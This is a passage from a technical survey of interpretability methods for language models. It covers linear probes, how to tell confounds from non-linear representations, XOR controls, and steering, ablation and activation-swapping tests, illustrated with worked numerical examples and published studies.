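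Multi-class linear probes, which had a separate weight vector for each mean, distinguished nine means from 300 to 700 with an accuracy of 0.87 at the first layer and 0.99 at the last. A single direction trained to distinguish 300 from 350 worked for nearby means but got worse for more distant ones. A researcher who tested only the multi-class probe would be able to decode the means almost perfectly and would see no sign of the curve.

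To steer the model's estimate of the mean from 300 to 500, Sarfati and colleagues moved the last-layer activations halfway along the straight line to the average activations for a mean of 700. The predictions shifted as intended, but their spread became much wider than the standard deviation of 100. Moving the activations along the fitted curve instead shifted the mean and largely preserved the spread. Steering along the straight line therefore also changed a second feature, the model's uncertainty, even though the pairs used to compute the line differed only in their mean.

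Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, applied the idea to behaviours such as power-seeking, where nobody knows the true curve. To measure curvature, they trained networks that compress activations into a few coordinates, then divided the length of the shortest path through the learned space by the straight-line distance between the coordinates. The ratio was well above 1 for many pairs of activations, which they take as evidence against linearity. But the path length depends on distances between activations, while the straight line uses the compressed coordinates, so a flat space that the compression stretches would also give a ratio different from 1. The measure also lengthens paths through regions where the networks disagree, so gaps in the data can raise the ratio.

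Raval and colleagues' steering method maps an activation into a space that includes products of two or three of its entries, takes a straight step there, and converts the result back into an activation. The path in the original space is therefore curved. The method outperformed linear steering on several behaviours in Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5-mini. Experiments on artificial data link this advantage to geometry more directly, because the researchers could set the curvature themselves. They placed two classes on patches of a sphere in 512 dimensions. Curved steering was consistently better only when the sphere was small and its surface therefore strongly curved. On those spheres, points steered with the curved method strayed about a third as far from the surface as points steered linearly.

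These results matter most for features with many values, such as numbers or degrees of confidence. For these, a researcher can fit one direction to the lower half of the range and another to the upper half. If the cosine between them is about as high as the cosine between directions fit to two random halves of comparable data, a straight line is probably adequate for that range. A feature with two values, such as true and false, may have no intermediate examples for a curve to pass through, and the difference of means connects the two averages exactly. For such a feature, it matters more whether the displacement between the averages stays the same across topics and kinds of sentence.

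Replacing the line with a curve also has drawbacks. Braun notes that a method that is too simple cannot make the required change, while one that is too flexible fits chance patterns in the training data. A few hundred pairs may be enough to estimate an average well but not a curve. Sarfati and colleagues tried a second form of curved steering, based on interpolating between the weights of their probes. Even with a known curve and unlimited training data, it preserved the spread only for means between about 300 and 500.

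## Telling confounds apart from non-linear representation

A truth probe trained on statements about cities may fail on statements about films, and a direction fitted to the films may have a low cosine similarity with the one fitted to the cities. A confound could explain both results. If true statements are usually more probable than false ones for cities but not for films, the two directions mix truth with probability in different proportions. But the model could also represent truth along different directions for cities and films, and then data without confounds would give the same results. Better data can remove a confound, but if the model represents truth differently for each topic, capturing it requires several directions or a method that takes the topic into account.

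### Four average activations

A crossed design, like the one in the evaluation-awareness study, can tell these explanations apart. Let A be the target feature and B the suspected confound, and collect texts for all four combinations of A and B. Write m₁₀ for the average activation when A is present and B is absent, and define m₀₀, m₀₁ and m₁₁ in the same way. When B is absent, A changes the activation by m₁₀ − m₀₀. When B is present, A changes it by m₁₁ − m₀₁. The interaction vector is the difference between these two displacements:

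(m₁₁ − m₀₁) − (m₁₀ − m₀₀) = m₁₁ − m₁₀ − m₀₁ + m₀₀.

If it is zero, A has the same direction at both levels of B. The effect of B itself cancels within each bracket, however large it is.

For example, suppose the averages are

m₀₀ = (0, 0, 0), m₁₀ = (1, 0, 0), m₀₁ = (0, 3, 0), m₁₁ = (1, 3, 2).

A then moves the activation by (1, 0, 0) when B is absent and by (1, 0, 2) when B is present, so the interaction vector is (0, 0, 2). The two displacements are 63 degrees apart.

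Now suppose B is present in 90% of texts with A and 10% of texts without it. The average activation with A is 0.9(1, 3, 2) + 0.1(1, 0, 0) = (1, 2.7, 1.8), and the average without A is 0.1(0, 3, 0) + 0.9(0, 0, 0) = (0, 0.3, 0). The difference of means is (1, 2.4, 1.8). The 2.4 comes from the confound and the 1.8 from the interaction.

| Data used for fitting | Difference of means | Cosine with A's displacement when B is absent | Cosine with A's displacement when B is present |
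|---|---|---|---|
| B in 90% of texts with A, 10% of the others | (1, 2.4, 1.8) | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| All four combinations equally common | (1, 0, 1) | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Only texts without B | (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Only texts with B | (1, 0, 2) | 0.45 | 1.00 |

Balancing the data removes the confound but not the interaction. The result, (1, 0, 1), is the average of A's two displacements and matches neither.

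A probe can still work despite an interaction. Along the balanced direction, m₀₀, m₁₀, m₀₁ and m₁₁ score 0, 1, 0 and 3, so a cut-off of 0.5 classifies all four correctly. Along the confounded direction, m₀₁ scores 7.2 and m₁₀ only 1, so texts with B alone rank far above texts with A alone. In this example the confound harms the classifier more than the interaction does, although both would distort steering.

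Accuracy can make the effect of an interaction look worse than it is. A probe fitted only to texts with B uses the direction (1, 0, 2). Those texts score 0 without A and 5 with it, so a natural cut-off is 2.5. Texts without B score 0 without A and 1 with it, so the probe classifies all of them as lacking A. If half of them have A, its accuracy on them is 50%, even though it ranks them perfectly. Computing AUROC separately at each level of B avoids this problem. The ranking fails only if B changes the direction of A's displacement enough. If m₁₁ were (−1, 3, 0), A would move the activation in opposite directions with and without B, as colour did in the Othello models, and the balanced difference of means would be zero.

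### Interaction or sampling error

In real data the estimated interaction vector is never exactly zero, because each of the four averages contains sampling error. With n texts per combination, the expected squared length of the error is 4/n times the total variance of the activations within a combination. If an activation has 4,096 entries, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, the total variance is about 41, and 100 texts per combination give an error of length about 1.3. This is longer than A's displacement of 1 in the texts without B. A long interaction vector is therefore weak evidence of an interaction until its length is compared with the length expected from sampling error alone.

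A permutation test can check whether the interaction between A and B is larger than chance would produce. One can subtract from each activation the part that A and B explain additively, then repeatedly shuffle the remainders among the texts and recompute the interaction vector. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles that give a vector at least as long as the real one. Shuffling the labels for A would instead test whether A has any effect at all. If the dataset contains each text in all four combinations of A and B, one can more simply compute an interaction vector for each text, flip the signs of these vectors at random many times, and compare the length of their average with that of the real average. This works because, without an interaction, the vectors should point one way as often as the opposite way.

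Such a test has to keep related texts together. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) used pairs of small symbolic worlds to test whether a language model represents the path it doesn't choose. A pair counted as a success only if the probe was right about both worlds. Sion first set the threshold at 25%, the rate expected if the probe guessed independently for each world. But a probe that always gives the two worlds opposite answers gets both right half the time, even if it assigns those answers at random. After finding this in simulations, Sion scored each world separately against 50% and flipped signs for whole families of related worlds. Scoring contrast pairs carries the same risk, because many probes are built to give the two members opposite answers.

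Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, estimate the size of an interaction without shuffling. They split the texts for each combination into two halves, compute the interaction in each half, and take the dot product of the two. The errors in the two halves are independent, so they cancel on average, and the expected dot product is the interaction's true squared length. They repeat the split 200 times to see how much the estimate varies.

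### Nouns, verbs and hidden third features

Houghton and colleagues applied this method to words that can be nouns or verbs, such as "walk". They averaged each word's activations separately as a noun and as a verb, then split each average into a part for the word, a part for the class, and an interaction, which is whatever is specific to that word in that class, such as "walk" as a verb. They tested 78 words in six models from the Pythia and OPT-BabyLM families.

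At the deepest layer, the word accounted for 66–85% of the squared length of these three parts, the class for 4–8%, and the interaction for 10–25%. The interaction was larger than the class effect, which a noun–verb probe is meant to find. If the interaction is three times as large as the class effect, a typical word's noun–verb displacement has a cosine of about 1/√(1 + 3) = 0.5 with the average displacement. For nouns used as subjects or objects, the class and the interaction were about equally large. In the input vectors, before any layer had processed the context, the interaction was below 1%.

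To test whether the interaction carries information about the class, Houghton and colleagues removed the average noun–verb direction from the activations and then trained a separate probe for each word. In Pythia 1.4B, these probes distinguished noun uses from verb uses with 94% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 50% when the researchers shuffled the labels within each word.

A single noun–verb direction therefore misses a lot, but the reason is less certain. "A park" and "to park" differ in meaning as well as in part of speech, and the change in meaning is not the same as that between "a saw" and "to saw". Even if the model represented meaning and part of speech as additive features, these changes in meaning would appear as an interaction between word and part of speech. Houghton and colleagues attribute only a small part of the interaction to the surrounding context, but that doesn't rule out differences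 in meaning as a cause.

A third feature that is present in only one of the four combinations produces the same interaction vector as a non-additive representation of A and B. The third entry of m₁₁ in the worked example could be such a feature. These features easily enter crossed datasets because researchers often have to write or rewrite the rarest combination themselves. In the evaluation-awareness study, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the prompts in only one combination, so any trace of its style would look like an interaction between context and format. Passing all four combinations through the same rewriting process would help. So would building a second dataset with a different writer and checking whether its interaction vector points in the same direction.

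A zero interaction vector cannot rule out a feature coded by magnitude, because the vector compares averages, in which the feature's positive and negative values cancel. It also cannot show whether a feature with many values is represented linearly, since any two points on a circle lie on a straight line.

### Exclusive-or labels

The exclusive-or (XOR) of A and B is true when exactly one of them is present. It makes a good test label because a linear probe cannot classify it correctly if the representation is additive. Additivity means that m₁₁ = m₁₀ + m₀₁ − m₀₀, so for any weights w,

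w·m₁₀ + w·m₀₁ = w·m₀₀ + w·m₁₁.

An XOR probe would need both scores on the left above its cut-off and both on the right below it. The left side would then be larger than the right, which contradicts the equation. If the combinations are equally common and equally noisy, the AUROC is exactly 0.5 for every direction, because each gain in ranking one pair of combinations comes with an equal loss in another. Accuracy can still reach 75% without any interaction, because a probe that detects "A or B" gets three of the four combinations right.

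In the worked example, x₁ + x₂/3 − x₃ equals 0, 1, 1 and 0 for m₀₀, m₁₀, m₀₁ and m₁₁, so it classifies XOR perfectly. The third entry is 2 when both features, A and B, are present and 0 otherwise, so the formula equals A + B − 2(A and B). The model in this example only responds in some extra way when both features occur together, but a linear probe can turn that response into an XOR even though the model has no use for one. Garg and colleagues therefore treat linear representation (how a model stores features) and linear accessibility (what a probe can read) as separate assumptions.

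Linear probes have detected XORs of features in a real language model. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, set out to disprove a claim that language models represent XORs of features for no obvious reason. He put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of statements about cities and their negations, then trained probes on the activations at the final full stop in layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B. A model has no obvious need to represent whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" occurs in a statement, yet probes classified XORs perfectly or almost perfectly in every case he tried. They still worked after he centred the activations for affirmative and negated statements separately, which made "not" itself undetectable to a linear probe.

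Readers of the post suggested several explanations. One was interference, in which a model computes A slightly differently when B is present because both computations share neurons or attention heads. A probe can read even a small systematic difference when the activations have thousands of dimensions. Another reader passed artificial vectors through randomly initialised networks and found that XORs can become readable there too, given some duplication of the inputs. Marks had doubted that chance alone explained his results, because he got different ones when he repeated the experiment on a copy of LLaMA with shuffled weights. But some of his probes on the shuffled network scored well below 50%, which led readers to a flaw in the data split. With only 1,500 statements in each set, a country that happens to have more true statements in the training part has more false ones in the test part,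 so a probe that learns the country's name does worse than chance. Marks agreed and ran a version with 10,000 inputs.

An attempted replication on another model gave weaker results. Its probes scored above 90% on the name "Alice" and on the sentiment of Amazon reviews, but at most 75% on their XOR, which is also the most an additive representation allows when the combinations are clean and equally common. The result still isn't quite null, because logistic regression would not normally find the 75% solution. In an additive representation the two XOR classes have the same mean, so the best fit sets every weight to zero.

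Marks saw a worrying consequence for ordinary probes. Suppose B is absent throughout the training data. Because B doesn't vary, it can't be a confound there, but its interaction with A can't be detected either. A and the XOR of A and B are the same label when B is absent and opposite labels when B is present. A probe trained without B therefore learns a mixture of the two, as with the true bit and the prescribed answer in Jayabahu's game. If the XOR has the larger effect on the activations, the probe ranks texts with B in reverse.

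In Marks's data, the XOR seems to have had the smaller effect. "Not" was visible along the first principal component and "Alice" along the third, while their XOR appeared only from the sixth onwards. A truth probe trained on Alice's statements also worked on Bob's. Probes transferred less well from affirmative to negated statements, which fits the earlier finding that polarity changes the apparent truth direction.

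A study with a crossed dataset can easily use XOR as a control. The researcher fits probes for A, B and their XOR with the same procedure and compares their AUROCs. If the AUROC for XOR stays near 0.5, the probes have found no linearly readable interaction. If XOR scores as well as A, a high score for A is weak evidence that the model represents A as a feature. The control suggested earlier for the evaluation-awareness data, a meaningless grouping of the four combinations, is an XOR label.

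### Testing on a combination left out of training

A stricter test is to fit the probe without some combinations of A and B, then test it on them. The cleanest version is to train the probe on texts without B and measure its AUROC on texts with B, then do the reverse. B is constant in each training set, so it cannot act as a confound, and AUROC is unaffected by any constant shift that B causes in the scores. If the probe still fails, the relation between A and the activations probably changes with B. The probe has to stay frozen during testing, since refitting it would let its direction change.

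Training on three combinations and testing on the fourth is riskier. Without m₁₁, no training text has both A and B, so the features have a correlation of −0.5 if the remaining combinations are equally common. The difference of means in the worked example is then (1, 0, 0) − (0, 1.5, 0) = (1, −1.5, 0). Even if the representation were additive, with m₁₁ = (1, 3, 0), m₁₁ would score −3.5 along this direction, below the score of 0 for m₀₀. A difference of means can therefore fail on the fourth combination because leaving it out of training created a confound. A well-fitted linear probe could avoid this, because the three remaining combinations are enough to tell A from B.

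Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, had Llama and Qwen models play a game of answering "left" or "right" to nonsense words such as "baf" and "teq". A hidden context occasionally switched, reversing the correct answer for every word. Zeng and Wang probed for the context and measured both ordinary decoding accuracy and accuracy on combinations of conditions left out of the probe's training. They also computed a parallelism score, the average cosine between the context's displacements under different conditions.

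In the original models, the context probe's ordinary accuracy was 0.750, but its accuracy on unseen combinations was only 0.591 (chance is 0.5). Most of what it had learned about the context therefore applied only to the combinations in its training data. After fine-tuning on sequences from the game, the two accuracies rose to 0.869 and 0.666. Probes for the nonsense word scored at least 0.992 whether or not they had seen the context they were tested in, with a parallelism score above 0.95. Since probes can transfer almost perfectly in these models, the method alone doesn't fully explain the context probe's poor transfer.

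A probe can transfer even when the displacements aren't parallel. In sessions where the models adapted to a switch after a single error, a probe for the context had an accuracy of 0.850 on unseen words, but the parallelism score was 0.495. An average cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, close to the 63 degrees in the worked example, where the probe also transfers. Sampling error also lowers the parallelism score, so a value below 1 doesn't by itself show that the direction depends on the condition.

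*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) pairs this kind of test with a control. It trains one probe to recognise an abstract rule across different vocabularies and an identical probe to recognise the visible word. If the model represents the rule, the first probe should transfer well and the second should be less accurate. But the second probe's accuracy need not be lower, because a model can represent the word on one axis and the rule on another. In the models that Zeng and Wang studied, the nonsense word remained almost perfectly decodable even when the context transferred well.

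### Linear and flexible probes before and after adjustment

Without a crossed dataset, a researcher can still compare a linear probe and a flexible one, each before and after adjusting for suspected confounds. If a confound explains the original score, adjustment should lower both probes' scores. If the representation is non-linear, the flexible probe should do much better than the linear one, with or without adjustment.

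*Molecules Meet Language* (Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues, 2026) completed this grid for a transformer trained on molecules. The model reads a molecule as a string of symbols, compresses it into a vector of 256 numbers, and reconstructs the string from that vector. The confounds are the string's length, the numbers of branch and ring symbols, and the variety of its symbols. The flexible probe is a small neural network. The table gives R², the share of variance that each probe explains on held-out molecules.

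| Property of the molecule | Linear, raw | Linear, adjusted | Flexible, raw | Flexible, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of atoms other than hydrogen | 0.975 | 0.655 | 0.996 | 0.933 |
| Share of carbon atoms with only single bonds | 0.895 | 0.831 | 0.982 | 0.966 |
| Number of bonds that can rotate freely | 0.691 | 0.475 | 0.909 | 0.849 |
| Number of spiro atoms (single atoms shared by two rings) | 0.088 | 0.073 | 0.628 | 0.608 |

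The number of atoms has a rank correlation of 0.976 with string length, so a probe could predict it well from length alone. The linear probe's score falls sharply after adjustment for confounds, which suggests that length accounted for much of it. The share of carbon atoms with only single bonds is the clearest case of a linear representation that the measured confounds don't explain. For spiro atoms, only the flexible probe works, and adjustment hardly changes either probe's score.

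The result for spiro atoms, which Elabid and colleagues take as evidence of a non-linear representation, has two other possible explanations. The model reconstructs 98% of test strings without error, so its vectors contain nearly everything about the molecule, and a flexible probe may be computing the count itself. The count could also depend non-linearly on a single direction. If it stayed at zero until the activation along that direction passed some point and then rose, a linear regression would fit poorly even though that direction contained all the information. Fitting a curve that predicts the count from the activation along one direction would test this.

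Elabid and colleagues subtract from the property whatever the confounds predict and leave the activations unchanged. If the property and the confound match perfectly, this leaves nothing of the property to predict, so the problem is obvious. It is less obvious when the activations are adjusted instead, as in the study of reasoning types, because the probe only falls to chance. However, the adjusted R² is a share of the remaining variance, so 0.655 for the number of atoms refers to a much smaller total than 0.975 does.

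The adjusted probe's direction is also a poor estimate of the target's direction. Suppose the target y and the confound f have correlation 0.8, and the activation is (y, 3f). The adjusted target is y − 0.8f, and least squares predicts it with the weights (1, −0.27). These weights point partly against the confound, although the target lies along (1, 0). Elabid and colleagues use adjusted targets only to decide which properties to study further, and steer with the probes for the original properties.

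### From results to likely causes

No single test separates all the explanations, but some combinations of results do narrow them down.

| Pattern of results | Likely cause | Still ambiguous? |
|---|---|---|
| The probe ranks B alone above A alone; the interaction vector is within sampling error; a probe fitted without B works with B | B is a confound | No, as far as B is concerned |
| The interaction vector is clearly non-zero; a frozen probe from balanced data still ranks badly at one level of B | A's direction depends on B | Yes: a third feature may be present in only one combination |
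| Balancing improves the probe, but A's displacement still differs between levels of B | A confound and an interaction | Yes, for the same reason |
| Accuracy falls when B changes, but AUROC within each level stays high | The scores shift or change scale; the ranking survives | Only the cause of the shift |
| Probe weights differ between datasets, but differences of means from balanced data agree | The probes cancel different distractors | No, if random halves of one dataset agree equally well |
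| XOR is as readable as A | Strong interactions, or separate clusters for each source of text | Yes |
| Linear probes fail and flexible ones succeed, before and after adjustment | Non-linear representation | Yes: the probe may compute the label, or the label may be a curve along one direction |
| All probes fall to chance after adjustment | A confound | Yes: perfect aliasing gives the same result |
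| Every probe fails, even on raw activations | The information is missing | Yes, unless the same method finds a comparable known feature |

The last row needs a positive control, a feature that the activations are known to contain. In Sion's experiment on unchosen paths, a probe scored 0.521 (p = 0.18), although the same method had passed its positive controls. Sion still concludes only that this probe didn't detect the unchosen path in these worlds, not that the model has no representation of it.

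### Planted features

The surest way to check a method is to run it on data where the answer is already known. In the simplest version, which requires no model, Houghton and colleagues generated artificial activations with known effects for item, class and interaction, and ran their full analysis on them. With 24 observations per combination and at least 768 dimensions, a planted interaction share of 0.100 gave a median estimate of 0.1007, and the method detected the interaction in every run. When there was no interaction, it falsely detected one in about 5% of runs. Increasing the variation between contexts to 50 times the variation between words and classes hardly changed the estimates.

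A second option is to train a small network on data with known structure. Houghton and colleagues built artificial languages with 60 words and four classes, and set how strongly the word, the class and their interaction affected the next token. Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, developed an interaction even when the language had none. Its median share was only 0.0056 in the widest networks, but the method detected it in 45% of runs. Linear networks cannot develop an interaction, because a linear function of additive inputs is additive. An interaction in a language model therefore doesn't prove that the training text contained anything specific to that combination of inputs, or that the interaction is useful to the model.

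The results of the first kind of test apply to real models to the extent that real activations resemble the artificial ones. The 5% false-alarm rate, for example, holds only if errors in the two halves of the data are independent. If both halves contain statements made from the same templates or passages from the same document, they share some errors, and the method will find interactions too often.

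Results from small trained networks show what can happen, but not how often or how strongly it happens in a language model. In the artificial languages, the effects of word and class overlapped less than expected by chance in wide ReLU networks. In the six language models, the overlap was 3.9 to 13 times chance and grew relative to chance as width increased, the opposite of the trend one would extrapolate from the small networks. The overlap still involved less than 1% of the word's effect.

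A compromise is to plant features in real activations from the model under study. The researcher assigns labels for A and B to the activations at random, then adds known vectors for A, B and their interaction. The noise and the correlations between entries still come from the real model, and only the added effects are artificial. Adding a confound without an interaction shows whether the analysis wrongly reports an interaction. Gradually weakening a planted interaction shows how small it can be before the analysis misses it. The researcher can report that size as a limit when the real interaction vector is indistinguishable from zero.

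## Testing what the direction does inside the model

Even a perfect probe score on a crossed dataset does not show that any later layer uses the direction. If changing the activation along the direction changes the output, the later layers respond to it. That result alone does not show that they respond to it on ordinary text, which has to be judged from the comparisons made alongside the intervention.

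### Adding, removing and swapping

Let v be a direction of length 1, h the activation for the current input, and h′ the activation for another input.

| Test | New activation | What a change in the output suggests | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | h + αv | The direction is sufficient | Random directions, with steps of the same length |
| Removing | h − (v·h)v | The direction is necessary | Subtracting an equally long random vector |
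| Swapping | h + (v·h′ − v·h)v | The value along v carries the target from one input to another | Swapping between inputs with the same target value; swapping the whole activation |

Testing against random directions rules out only the possibility that any large change to the activations would have had the same effect. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with any given direction, so it barely overlaps with the target feature or any particular confound. A direction fitted to shuffled labels is a stricter control because it tends to align with the directions in which activations vary most. In the study of reasoning types, the fitted direction did not clearly outperform even random directions.

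When researchers remove a direction from an activation, the control has to remove a component of the same size. Projecting out a random direction removes only about 1/4,096 of the activation's squared length, so the output would stay the same whatever the model does. If v·h is far from zero on all ordinary text, setting it to zero can disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the target, so many researchers set it to its average instead.

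All three tests also need measures of both general damage and concepts that should stay the same. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3.1 8B rate the coherence of each altered text and computed how improbable the text was to that model. They used 210 open-ended prompts, such as "In ten years, I hope to have accomplished", so that a model could bring in the steered topic without spoiling its answer. Interventions often made the text less coherent and did worse overall than asking for the topic in the prompt. On simple topics, probes and steering vectors also did worse than methods that work through the model's output vocabulary. Bhalla and colleagues think the probes and vectors had probably learned spurious correlations.

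### Switching the output language

*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) applied two of these tests to the language in which a model answers. For each layer of Qwen 3.5-2B and Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, Srivastav computed the top 150 principal components of activations from 20,000 translated sentence pairs and kept the component that best separated the two languages. The average distance between the languages along that component was the unit for steering.

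With English prompts, Qwen normally produced no Chinese. Adding five units of the direction at layer 18 raised the share of Chinese characters to 0.994, compared with 0.027 for random directions of the same length. Steering Chinese prompts the opposite way lowered the share from 0.890 to 0.001, while random directions lowered it to 0.866. Steering between English and Spanish also worked, so the result doesn't depend on a change of script. In Llama's late layers, random directions also changed the language, though less.

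The share of Chinese characters is a poor measure by itself, since a model that repeats one Chinese character would score 1. At Qwen's last layer, steering produced almost pure Chinese at every strength, but much of it was repetitive. Srivastav therefore also measured repetition. At layer 17, a step of three units gave a Chinese share of 0.949 with repetition of only 0.043.

According to the study, steering changed the language of an answer but preserved its meaning. In one example, a Spanish refusal of a harmful request became an English refusal. Another example fits that claim less well. When asked about a statement by a diabetes researcher, the unsteered model began to discuss the statement, while the model steered towards Spanish replied that it hoped the information was useful and asked what the question was about. A few examples cannot show whether language and content are separate.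 Testing this would require a score for content, such as a rating of how well each steered answer matches a translation of the original.

Removing the direction had less effect than adding it. For Chinese prompts, removing it in Qwen's early and middle layers left the share of Chinese in the output at 0.890. Removing it at the last layer lowered the share to 0.176, and in Llama the share fell from 0.934 to 0.26. The rest of the output was mostly English. Spanish was even harder to suppress. Srivastav concludes that language is partly redundant in these models, with several directions carrying it.

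Removing a direction may have no effect even when the model uses it, because other directions can carry the same information. Suppose two coordinates are both 1 for Chinese and 0 for English, and the model writes Chinese whenever their sum exceeds 0.5. Adding 1 to either coordinate switches an English answer to Chinese. Removing either one from a Chinese answer leaves a sum of 1, so the answer stays Chinese. Neither coordinate is necessary on its own, although the model uses both, and the answer switches to English only when both are removed. Later layers can also recompute the feature from whatever remains, and some components become active only when others fail. A removal that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use the direction.

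The language result could also arise because a principal component only estimates the language direction. If its cosine with the true direction were 0.8, removing it would leave 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the difference between the languages along the true direction, even if the model had no redundancy. To distinguish this explanation from redundancy, one could fit a new probe after the removal, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe can tell the languages apart. Each removal damages the model further, so the control has to subtract the same number of vectors, with the same lengths.

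The switch to English is also weaker evidence than it seems for Srivastav's suggestion that English is a general default. The study removes the direction by moving every activation to the midpoint between the two languages. If the model changes language at a point closer to Chinese, activations at the midpoint will produce English whether or not it is a general default.

### Separate features with shared effects

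Most steering studies measure one concept at a time. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured four: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They generated 382,884 training sentences from a grammar that labelled each sentence for all four concepts. This let them set the correlation between any two values, such as positive sentiment and science, and see what probes and sparse autoencoders learned about Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

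Probes recovered the concepts best. Their scores held steady until the correlation in the training data reached about 0.5, then declined. The scores of sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from differences between activations, held steady until the correlation reached 1, as expected in theory. Most autoencoder features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. Adding features to a probe kept improving it substantially until it had at least ten.

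These results suggest that steering a feature should change one concept. To test this, Mueller and colleagues chose the autoencoder feature with the largest estimated effect on each concept, set it to five times its highest value in the training data, and used probes on the final layer to measure all the concepts. The target concept usually increased, but many others also rose or fell. Selectivity, the change in the target divided by the summed changes in the other concepts, averaged about 0.3 in Pythia and 0.25 in Gemma for ordinary sparse autoencoders. Together, the other concepts changed three to four times as much as the target, although this change was spread over several concepts.

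Correlations in the autoencoder's training data don't explain this, because selectivity was about the same at a correlation of 0.1 as at 0.9. The features also didn't interfere with each other. When Mueller and colleagues steered two at once, the effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an R² between 0.93 and 1.00.

The effects of steering two features can add up exactly even if each feature changes more than one concept. Suppose steering one feature raises the score for tense by 1 and for sentiment by 0.5, and steering another raises tense by 0.5 and sentiment by 1. Steering both raises each score by 1.5, the sum of the separate effects. Effects add this way whenever the scores depend linearly on the activation. Even perpendicular directions can affect the same concept, because later layers detect a concept using weights that need not be perpendicular to the directions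 of other concepts.

The experiment may overstate the problem. Five times the highest normal value is a large push, and the final-layer probes were trained only on ordinary activations. They distinguished the concepts on those, but an extreme activation may change their outputs in ways that don't appear in the generated text. Rating the generated sentences for all four concepts would show whether the text changes too.

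### Swapping through an unused pathway

Swapping seems safer than adding, since the new value along v comes from a real input. But the rest of the activation comes from a different input, and the combination may be one that the model never produces. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the danger with a network that copies a number x to its output:

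h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The first entry varies with x but doesn't affect the output, while the second would affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries x to the output. When x = 1, swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2 with an input where x = 5 changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. This is the correct output for x = 5, even though the third entry hasn't changed. The swap works by adding half the difference between the two inputs' first entries to the second entry, which is otherwise always zero.

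Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small. Given "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary", and it relies on the order of the names to do so. They trained two directions with distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until swapping along it changes the output as intended. One was in the residual stream after layer 8, and the other was in that layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part that processes each position separately. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. The table shows how much swapping along each direction reduced the log odds of the right name over the wrong one. Above 100%, the log odds favor the wrong name on average.

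| What the swap replaced | Reduction in preference | Answers that changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of that direction that can affect the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The MLP has 3,072 internal entries but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 internal dimensions can't affect its output. Removing the part of the trained direction that lies in those dimensions cut its effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. This removal should have made little difference if the direction represented the order of the names. Replacing the whole MLP activation even made the model slightly more confident in the right name.

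In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that this is a fact about distributed representations rather than an illusion. They show that the correct direction in the copying network, (0, 0, 1), also fails the test. Its effective part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along that part changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. They also regard changing 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. They point out that the percentage reduction can be large without mattering, as when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025.

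The first objection is right about the test, so a large loss after removing the ineffective part doesn't prove that a direction is spurious. The second is weaker. The model's average preference was 3.5 in log odds, or about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% reduction would bring that down to about 6.5 to 1. As Makelov and colleagues note, a few components with such an effect would together change the model's answer. Neither objection explains why one direction in the MLP should have such a large effect when replacing the entire activation has no comparable effect. The two sides disagree mostly about what to call this. A researcher who wants to know how the model handles ordinary sentences should not count the MLP direction as part of the explanation.

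Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain when a part can have a larger effect than the whole. Let Δ be the difference between the two activations, and let w be the gradient, which gives the change in the output per small step along each entry. To a first approximation, swapping along v changes the output by

(w·v)(v·Δ).

These effects, summed over a full set of perpendicular directions, equal w·Δ, the effect of swapping everything. Swapping along some of the directions can therefore have a larger effect than swapping everything only if swapping along the rest moves the output the opposite way.

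For example, suppose two inputs' activations differ by Δ = (1, 0), and the output is the dot product of the activation with w = (1, 1). Swapping the whole activation changes the output by 1, and so does swapping only along Δ. Swapping along the direction halfway between Δ and w changes it by 1.207, and swapping along the perpendicular direction changes it by −0.207. The halfway swap has a larger effect than the full swap because it also changes the second entry, which is the same in both inputs. If w is (0, 1), swapping the whole activation has no effect, but swapping along the direction halfway between Δ and w changes the output by 0.5.

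Training a direction to have the largest possible effect favours such mixtures. On the CausalGym benchmark, distributed alignment search typically scores two to three times as high as swapping the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions on the last activation before the output in fourteen models. Most of the excess disappeared when they rewarded the direction for matching the effect of the real change of input, and not for exceeding it. By this standard, even the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 that Makelov and colleagues present as a success has a somewhat inflated effect, at 140.7% compared with 123.6% for the whole residual stream.

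### Maps that fit any network

Distributed alignment search is limited to linear subspaces. Some researchers allow a more flexible alignment map, a function that translates activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm and back. They change a variable, translate the result into an activation, and check whether the model's output matches the algorithm's.

If the map is unrestricted, this check is uninformative. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, such a map can align any algorithm perfectly with any network. One condition is that different inputs always produce different activations. Roughly, the map can then identify the input from the activation, run the algorithm itself, and return an activation that leads to the required output. In experiments on the name task and an equality task, flexible maps matched the algorithm almost perfectly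 even in networks with random weights.

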